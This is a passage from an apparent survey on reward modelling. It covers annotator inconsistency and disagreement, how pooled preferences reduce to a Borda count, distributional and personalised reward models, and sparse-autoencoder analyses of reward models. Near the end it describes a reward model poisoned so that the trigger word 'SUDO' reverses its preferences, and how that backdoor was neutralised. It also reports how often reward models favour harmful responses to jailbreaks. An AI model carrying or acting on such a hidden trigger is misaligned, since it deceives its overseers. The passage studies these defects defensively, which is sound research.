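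Another objection is that annotators were inattentive. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. But someone can pass a check and still rush through a greeting an hour later, and inattention could also explain the link with content if people attend less to dull exchanges. The greeting's scores would be useless as evidence of a preference whether the annotator was inattentive or had no preference, but the remedies differ. Slower work or better pay might help an inattentive annotator, while someone with no preference needs a way to say so.

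### Repeated choices between two responses

PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, whereas most preference training uses choices between two responses. A person's scores could drift by 20 points without changing which of two replies they choose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests choices more directly. Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on stored information about them. The researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, so the choice shouldn't have been trivial.

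Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were consistent in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap between these rates could be due to chance, and the overall rate is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model.

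An agreement rate of 68% can arise in very different ways. Suppose the participants had a lasting preference about every pair but picked the response they preferred only 80% of the time. Their two choices would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Now suppose they had a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. The choices would agree in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of cases. (Both calculations ignore the option to call the responses about the same, which some participants may have switched to.)

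If the first explanation is right, every label carries some information, and a perfect reward model could predict 80% of individual choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be defensible. If the second is right, 64% of the labels are non-attitudes, and even a perfect reward model could predict only 68% of choices. Asking a third time wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that 52% of pairs would get the same answer all three times.

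### Changing the question or the order

Asking for a rating instead of a choice can also change which response wins, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of responses. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. They gave opposite winners for 14.2%, and for the rest, one gave a tie and the other a winner. When both gave a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time. The researchers collected the two kinds of judgement independently and not necessarily from the same people, so some of the mismatch may be disagreement between annotators.

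The format people used to evaluate answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. Pairs built from PRISM's ratings might therefore have had different winners if the same participants had chosen between the answers directly.

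AI judges' verdicts often depend on the order of the responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in several languages and found that they kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two responses were swapped. They chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. Repeating the same request is a poor check on AI-labelled datasets, because a judge can be highly repeatable and still depend on order. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 exact repeats, but changed about 9% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

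*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had human annotators repeat ratings after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the question, and never differed by more than one point. But they were rating how similar the two responses were, and they may be less consistent about which one they prefer. A habit of choosing the first response only adds noise if the developer randomises the order, but it will look like a preference for one model if that model's answers always come first.

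Developers could test their own annotators' consistency at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to judge an individual reliably. With 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement rate is 68% could easily score between 50% and 85%. Developers could pool all 500 repeats to estimate the project's average rate to within about four percentage points and to get a rough idea of which kinds of request produce stable choices.

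## What happens when annotators disagree?

Two annotators with firm, stable preferences can still choose different responses, but datasets with one label per pair can't show this disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive.

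The researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs and noted likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. They cited response length most often, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. They cited mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in taste or in how people read the request. A developer who treats every minority choice as an error would lose information about those differences.

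### A mild majority and a strong minority

Pooling everyone's choices, or taking a majority vote, also discards how much each person cared. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A by 0.1 units of value, while 40% prefer response B by 0.9 units. If they all choose the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the time and a reward model scores it higher. But the average difference in value between A and B is

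0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30

so B is worth more on average. No cleverer analysis of the same labels could reveal this. If the majority preferred A by 0.9 and the minority preferred B by 0.1, the labels would be identical, yet A would be worth 0.50 more.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method that receives only pooled comparisons can always rank responses by their average value. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms those who need the money. The researchers call the students' income "hidden context" because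 it affects the choices but the reward model never receives it.

People's hesitation can reveal some of the missing information about how much they care. If each annotator in the first example chose according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the units of value as scores, the majority would pick A only 52% of the time and the minority would pick B 71% of the time. A would then win just 43% of comparisons, and the labels would correctly favour B. If the scores were multiplied by 20, making everyone more decisive, A would win 53%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the average value a developer could lose in the worst case grows as people become more decisive, because decisive people choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

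The highest average isn't necessarily the right goal either. Averaging assumes that one person's 0.9 can be weighed against another person's 0.1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Reward models and the Borda count

With more than two responses, pooling annotators' preferences works like an election. Suppose a user wants a plan for a weekend in Rome, and three candidate responses focus on nightlife, museums and parks, respectively. Sixty percent of the annotators like the nightlife plan best, then museums, then parks. The other 40% like museums best, then parks, then nightlife.

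| Response | Preferred to nightlife | Preferred to museums | Preferred to parks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightlife | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Museums | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Parks | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

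Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. When training has made the loss as small as possible, nudging the score of any response y no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of Pr(y preferred to z)

where z is a randomly drawn candidate. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, which rises with y's score. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

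In the Rome example, the museum plan scores 0.31 points higher than the nightlife plan. The model therefore predicts that annotators will choose the museum plan 58% of the time, but they chose it only 40% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head.

The result also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Without the parks plan, nightlife would win 60–40, even though nobody would have changed their mind about nightlife or museums. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the nightlife fans pretended to prefer parks to museums, the museum plan's Borda count would fall to 40% and nightlife would win.

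Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the model instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. Nightlife wins two, museums one and parks none, so this seemingly routine data cleaning swaps the top two responses.

Real reward models only approximate the Borda count because they have limited data and must score every response with the same network. The shared network can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

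### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each response a range of possible scores, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the chance of preferring A is

Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large s means that the response's value depends heavily on something the model doesn't receive, such as who is judging. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

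They tested the method on HH-RLHF, training a model on its helpfulness and harmlessness labels together without indicating which instruction applied to which pair. To summarise the effect of hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text itself accounts for. With the mean-and-deviation version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two sets of labels.

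The researchers then used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious. The cautious versions below score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. The researchers tested each version on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

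| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the standard model until the researchers scored responses cautiously. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

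Differences between two sets of instructions are probably easier to detect than differences between people following the same instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether models could detect the second kind in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than chance at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones. The mean-and-deviation method reached AUCs of 0.549 and 0.573 but predicted choices much less accurately. A revised version, trained on every annotator's label and strength of preference, reached 0.615 and 0.582 and predicted choices as well as the ordinary models did. The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2's ratings. These models can help a developer find pairs worth rereading, but they miss too many disagreements to replace asking several people.

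The AI judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on MultiPref also picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed on which response was better (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%).

### Which features divide annotators?

A wide distribution of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not which property of it they disagree about. The readable features from a sparse autoencoder can help here. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment their own weight on a feature:

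Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j,a · z_j + γ · ℓ_Δ), where β_j,a ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

This model is the earlier regression, except that each annotator a has their own weight, β_j,a, for feature j. The model assumes that these weights follow a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model. A large τ_j means that annotators differ greatly in how they weight feature j, and the researchers call such a feature subjective.

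For prose instead of lists, annotators' weights have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. An annotator prefers prose if their weight is above zero, which is 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, 19% of values lie above that point, close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues report. Nearly one annotator in five therefore prefers prose, even though it loses about three-quarters of its comparisons overall.

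The table applies the same calculation to the five most subjective features and, for contrast, to one of the least subjective.

| Feature | Mean weight | Spread | Implied share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
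| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Doesn't discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows why the spread is a better measure of disagreement than the share of people on the other side of zero. Annotators split 61–39 over avoiding the subject of food, but almost all their weights are tiny.

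To estimate the spread, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each annotator and then combined the results, allowing for the uncertainty in each. This should keep one annotator's inconsistency from being mistaken for a difference between people. When they split the annotators into two random halves, the features' spreads had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the halves. The 18% figure is less certain because it depends on the weights being normally distributed. Annotators also had different conversations, so someone who asked for a lot of condolence letters could seem to prefer prose in general.

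Some of the disagreement varies with annotators' demographics. Preference for prose or lists varied with age, education and gender. Preferences about letter templates, traditional and cautious choices, gradual preparation, sustainability and technological solutions varied by country. Political views were linked most clearly to preferences about cultural or spiritual reflections, then sustainability, and more weakly to those about community ties and technology. Movva and colleagues publish significance tests for these differences but not their size or direction, so we can't tell whether older annotators like prose more or less than younger ones. The country comparison also covers only people who used English.

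### Personalising one feature

If annotators differ on a feature, a reward model could learn each person's weight on it. Movva and colleagues tried this only with prose and lists. They fitted a shared model to annotators who had made fewer than 100 choices. For each annotator with 100 or more choices, they used one to 16 conversations to estimate a personal adjustment to the prose weight, then tested the predictions on that person's remaining conversations.

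A few conversations are weak evidence about an annotator, so the method pulls each annotator's estimate towards the shared weight. Suppose the weight estimated from one annotator's choices alone is +0.5, with a standard error of 0.42, the same as the spread between annotators. The method's estimate is then halfway between +0.5 and the shared −0.37, at about +0.07. More conversations would shrink the standard error and bring the estimate closer to the weight based on that annotator's choices alone.

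With 16 conversations, personalisation raised the AUC by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, picking those with the strongest contrasts between prose and lists worked better than picking at random. The gain is small partly because only 16% of pairs contrast prose with lists, and the adjustment has no effect on the rest. The researchers wanted to personalise several features at once, but Community Alignment has too few choices per person to estimate many weights reliably.

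The researchers chose a formatting feature because a mistake about it does little harm. Someone who gets paragraphs instead of bullets still receives the same information. A model that learned a user's politics could give them answers that confirm what they already believe, and the researchers cite earlier warnings about such echo chambers. The worry is realistic, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile makes models agree inappropriately more often. Personalising political features might well predict choices better too, since preferences on several of them vary with annotators' politics. But leaving them out is a judgement about what is good for users, which a higher AUC wouldn't settle. Readable features let a developer make that choice, whereas a model that learns a user's tastes as a whole could pick up politics along with formatting.

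### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Making annotators pick one response can also suggest disagreement when they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three AI-written responses was acceptable, with three participants judging each of 107 prompts. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, and a dataset that keeps only the preferred response would lose one of them.

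Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the responses that a single-winner rule would discard "hidden consensus".

The 70% figure is good evidence that these participants often saw more than one answer as acceptable. The 79% figure adds less than it seems to, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have led about 80% of prompts to meet the same standard. Even for the stricter standard of two or more unanimously accepted responses, the result of 21.5% is close to the 18% expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of shared views. For example, on whether private companies should use Malay, people accepted both a practical answer about business and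 one about national identity.

The study didn't train a reward model, and a real one could give both answers high scores. But pairwise choices alone can't show whether two closely matched responses are both good or both bad, so a developer who wants to know has to ask annotators about each response separately.

### Releasing individual annotators' labels

Researchers can study disagreement only if a dataset preserves it. HelpSteer2's developers originally published average scores and left out the examples with the most disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref to release the individual judgements. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank want such releases to become standard, so that others can investigate why annotators disagree and train models that represent more than one view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share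 of annotators who preferred each response as training data, so a 3–1 split in MultiPref counts as 75% rather than as a win. In one of its four datasets, the votes come from reward models instead of people.

Individual labels are most useful when they show which choices came from the same person. Suppose prose wins half of all comparisons with lists. The annotators might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer prose and the other half lists. One choice per person can't distinguish these cases. With two choices each, indifferent annotators would contradict themselves half the time, and annotators with strong preferences rarely would. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of preference exist in a population and how common each one is.

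Cost is the usual objection to collecting several labels per pair. Four judgements on each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs cost about as much as single judgements on 40,000 pairs. A developer can spend less by collecting repeated labels for only part of the dataset. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 of its prompts. Recording an anonymous identifier with each choice costs almost nothing, and it was enough for the random-slopes model. But publishing identifiers with detailed demographics could make some annotators recognisable, so developers may need to release less about each person.

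### Pooling, personalising or modelling the disagreement

Pooling makes sense when a model has to treat everyone alike, as with a rule about which requests to refuse. It uses every label, reduces the effect of individual mistakes and tends to favour answers that most people can accept. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank compare such cases to a court, which must issue one ruling but can record the judges' dissents alongside it. The main objection is that a majority with mild preferences can outvote people with much more at stake, like the students who needed the Pell Grant.

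A better voting rule can reduce this problem but not remove it. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single score. It trains a model whose answers do well in comparisons with those of any other model. Gölz and colleagues divide the best achievable average value by the average value each method achieves, so a lower ratio is better. When people are decisive, the worst-case ratio for Nash learning is at most about half that for standard RLHF, and no method can guarantee a lower one from a single comparison per person. These are limits over all possible populations, not measurements of real ones. In the example with the mild majority, Nash learning would also choose A if everyone always picked the response they preferred.

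When users can safely receive different answers, as with prose and lists, personalising avoids the need for a compromise. But it risks creating echo chambers, and it may work worst for the people who need it most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' judgements on 46 datasets, covering qualities such as politeness and hate speech. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, and weren't significantly better for those who had supplied more judgements. Careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, which may explain part of the result. The study compared different people, so it doesn't rule out that more data from the same person would help, as it did in Movva and colleagues' experiment.

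Modelling the disagreement keeps information that pooling loses, without requiring a profile of each user. A developer can use it to find divisive prompts, have the model ask users what they meant, or avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. But the model still has to give an answer, and the distribution of scores doesn't determine whose preferences should count. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution gives the strongest objectors a near-veto. That may be sensible for a request that could lead to violence, but it would make little sense for choosing between paragraphs and bullet points.

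## What does looking inside the reward model add?

The features described so far show what the labels in a dataset correlate with. In RLHF, however, the language model learns from a reward model's scores, which can differ from the patterns in the labels. For example, Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model depended on length more heavily than the annotators' slight preference for longer answers would suggest. Researchers therefore have to examine the reward model itself to learn what it relies on.

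### Testing whether a feature affects the score

A reward model processes a text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features, much as Movva and colleagues' autoencoder rewrites the difference between two embeddings. These few features are drawn from a far longer list than in Movva and colleagues' autoencoder, often tens of thousands, because the list has to cover whatever the model represents about a text and not only how two responses differ.

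*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), an early study, used autoencoder features to estimate what feedback a preference-tuned language model had learned. In 2024, Smith and Brinkmann applied autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter preference model and found that it had learned some undesirable features.

Suppose a feature for bullet points is active in most high-scoring responses. The reward model may favour bullets, or it may favour practical advice, which often comes in bullets. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by switching the feature off and leaving the others alone:

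effect of feature j = r(z) − r(z with z_j set to 0)

Here z is the list of feature activations, and r(z) is the model's score when it continues its calculation from the vector reconstructed from z. If a response scores 2.0 with the bullet-point feature and 1.2 without it, the feature contributes 0.8 points. Removing the feature lowers the response's predicted chance of beating a rival that scores 1.0 from 73% to 55%. If the score stays at 2.0 without the feature, the model doesn't depend on that feature at that layer, although another feature may carry the same information.

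Both scores have to come from a reconstructed vector, because reconstruction changes the score even when nobody edits a feature. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this change ranged from 0.65 to 1.14 points across the first ten layers of a reward model.

An edit of this kind provides evidence only about the reward model. It does not show why the annotators chose as they did, or whether a language model trained on the scores will acquire the same preference.

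### SARM: a score built from features

An ordinary reward model ends by combining thousands of unreadable numbers into one score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced those numbers with autoencoder features. Their model, SARM, calculates a weighted sum:

r = w_1 · z_1 + w_2 · z_2 + … + w_M · z_M

Each z is a feature's activation at the last token of the response, and each w is a weight learned from preference pairs. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, M is 65,536 and at most 192 activations are nonzero. A developer can therefore split any score into at most 192 contributions.

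The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama as it processed 50 million passages of web text. They then replaced the layers above the middle with the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the remaining layers and the weights on 80,000 preference pairs compiled by the company Skywork. Humans labeled some of these pairs, but AI models labeled most of them. Finally, GPT-4o described the features based on texts that activated them. For example, a feature for "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

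On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models rank better answers first, SARM scored 73.6. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same collection, scored 71.8. When the researchers replaced SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Readable features didn't reduce overall accuracy here, but about 70% of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, questions with several equally good answers. SARM did worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2). SARM has half of Llama's layers, so a closer comparison would use the same half-sized model with ordinary scoring weights.

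SARM makes it simple to test a feature's causal effect on scores, because doubling the feature's weight adds exactly w · z to the score of every response in which it is active and leaves all other scores unchanged. Zhang, Shi and colleagues used a method from SAFER, a 2025 study of safety preferences, to find the feature most closely associated with safe responses, then multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose clearly for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly moved for all other responses taken together. Those other responses include both the rejected answers to safety prompts and everything unrelated to safety, so a rise in the rejected answers' scores, which would cancel some of the benefit, would be hard to see.

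### SparseRM: a small scorer built on selected features

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared sparse features with ordinary activations more directly. They left a language model unchanged, ran chosen and rejected responses through it, and counted how often each feature of a publicly available autoencoder was active in each group. They kept the 128 features most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in activation space, so a response gets 256 numbers that measure how far its activations point in those directions. A small network turns these numbers into a score.

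The researchers trained this scorer on about 1,000 pairs for each of three tasks. People and AI jointly labeled the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The TruthfulQA labels mark which answer is true, so they don't measure anyone's preference. The third dataset consists of red-teaming conversations. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each version ranked correctly, using activations from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

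| Input to the small network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions scored one to three points higher than random ones, but the full activations did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. The features' own activations, which are the readable part, worked less well as input than the selected directions.

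Liu and colleagues found an advantage for SparseRM when they used it to choose training data. A language model wrote a good and a bad answer to each prompt, and the researchers discarded the pairs that the scorer ranked the wrong way round and trained on the rest with DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model tuned with SparseRM's selection assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.7% when the scorer used all the activations and 78.1% with no scorer. With 1,000 test pairs, the lead over the scorer that used all the activations is twelve pairs, which could easily be chance. SparseRM also led by 0.9 points on red-teaming. The researchers attribute the gain to features that stay more stable when the text comes from a different source, which could be right.

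### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

Sun and colleagues edited existing reward models instead of building new ones like SARM and SparseRM. They aimed to reduce the models' preference for formatted text without further training. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair had the same words, but one had headings, bold type and other Markdown formatting, and the other was in plain text. For each autoencoder feature, they calculated how much more active it was in the formatted version. They kept ten features, favouring those with a large and consistent difference across pairs. One of the ten responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. Most of the strongest candidates were in the second, third and fourth layers of the network, where models tend to represent surface properties of text.

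When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and lets the calculation continue. The researchers tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard pairs the incorrect one does, and in the Normal pairs the styles match. These are the average accuracies for six reward models based on Llama:

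| Version of the reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten formatting features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference between formatted and plain text subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

A scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate on Easy and Hard pairs. The original models were 42 points less accurate on Hard pairs, and SteerRM reduced this gap to about 30 points, so most of the effect of style remained. RM-Bench also varies length, which probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. Accuracy on the Normal pairs fell by only about a point, which suggests the edit did little harm to judgements of content.

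The last row of the table gives results without an autoencoder. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between formatted and plain versions and subtracted all of it. Accuracy fell sharply, which they attribute to formatting and content being entangled in the raw activations. But for two of the six models, accuracy was about 20% on Easy pairs and 81% on Hard ones, so the subtraction seems to have replaced a preference for formatting with an equally strong preference for plain text. Subtracting only part of the difference might have worked better.

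The same features don't suit every reward model. Features selected on a Skywork model raised the Hard accuracy of the Tulu 3 reward model by 28 points but cut its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. A developer also has to decide whether a preference for structured answers is a fault. LMArena's voters and most of Community Alignment's annotators like such answers, and switching off formatting features would remove that preference along with the tendency to overrate wrong answers that look tidy.

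### Detecting rankings that change with the wording

A reward model can also reverse its ranking when someone rewords the responses without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) presents a detector for such reversals. The researchers used HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs, labelled by crowdworkers, that a reward model ranked correctly. In one test, GPT-4o reworded the five most influential tokens in each response up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking reversed. In another, the researchers appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. With a Skywork reward model, rewording reversed 41% of the correct rankings and the added phrases reversed 36%.

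To build the detector, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations. They averaged each feature over the tokens of each response, took the absolute difference between the two responses' averages, and trained a small network to tell altered pairs from original ones. The baseline was the same network with raw activations as input. The table gives AUCs for the Skywork model, including on kinds of alteration that the detector hadn't been trained on.

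| Alteration | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded by GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.988 |
| Reworded by Claude, after training on GPT-4o's rewordings | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| Added phrases | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Added phrases with new wording | 0.746 | 0.975 |

The gap is large, but the detector may not be measuring instability. Every altered pair in the test had a reversed ranking and every original pair had a correct one, so a network could do well just by detecting text that a language model had rewritten. The results with Claude partly fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when the rewriter changed. A better test would include reworded pairs whose ranking stayed the same.

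Restoring the correct ranking was harder than detecting an alteration, and the autoencoder helped with a backdoor but not with rewording. Earlier researchers had put the backdoor in one of the reward models by poisoning its training data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reversed its preferences. Suppressing the 200 features that responded most strongly to this trigger restored 95.1% of the rankings, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features and 0.8% for an edit to the raw activations. The autoencoder had thus isolated what the trigger changed. For reworded responses, the selected features did about as well as random ones, restoring 35.4% of the rankings compared with 34.8%.

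### Do simple classifiers work as well?

An autoencoder calculates its features from the raw activations, so it can't add information, but it may make the existing information easier to use. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers on the activations of ordinary language models for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, then checked whether including classifiers based on autoencoder features among the options improved the result on new examples.

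The autoencoder classifiers did not improve results overall when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. With activations from the last token only, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks.

The choice of baseline had a large effect. When the autoencoder classifiers could use every token of a text but the baselines could use only the last one, the autoencoder classifiers did better on 19.6% of tasks. After Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a method that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the autoencoder classifiers did better on only 8.7%.

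This matters for the instability detector, whose raw baseline averaged the activations over all tokens before classifying them. Averaging first blurs a change to a few words. The autoencoder processed each token separately and averaged afterwards, so it could preserve such a change. The researchers also tried a linear classifier and principal components on the raw activations. Both did poorly on rewording, but they also averaged over tokens first. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder would beat a classifier that weights tokens.

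A developer therefore has little reason to expect an autoencoder to predict choices better than a good classifier on raw activations. SparseRM's results and Movva and colleagues' comparisons with full embeddings also suggest this. An autoencoder is still useful because it gives a list of separate parts. A classifier trained to detect unsafe answers gives one direction for "unsafe", whereas an autoencoder may divide it into insults, criminal advice and other themes without the developer having to name them in advance. The developer can then read, edit or leave alone each theme.

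Individual autoencoder features can also help find flaws in data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. According to a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the sentences were mislabeled. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than a classifier trained on the faulty labels, probably because the autoencoder had learned the feature without using the labels. However, the classifier also revealed many of the errors once the researchers looked for them.

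### When a feature's name is wrong

A feature's description may name the wrong property even if the feature affects the score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another feature, described as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

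Completeness is a likely confound in reward models, because finished answers tend to be better in many other ways. SARM takes its features from the last token of a response, so the way an answer ends may affect them a great deal. Two of the three published examples for its "calculations and programming" feature end with a boxed final answer, and one of the three for "ethical considerations" is only an offer to answer further questions. These features might partly track whether a response reaches a proper ending.

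Raising a feature's weight wouldn't reveal that its description is wrong. If the "ethical" feature actually responds to complete answers, a higher weight will raise the scores of complete answers. Many of those are also ethical, so the description will seem correct. Testing the description requires changing the text, for example by comparing a complete but unethical answer with an ethical one that breaks off halfway.

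### RewardExplainer: testing explanations by editing responses

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such text edits into its method and uses no autoencoder. A language model is given a prompt and two responses, told which one a particular reward model scored higher, and asked to propose reasons, such as "breaks the process into ordered steps". To test a reason, a second language model adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the addition raises the reward model's score and the removal lowers it.

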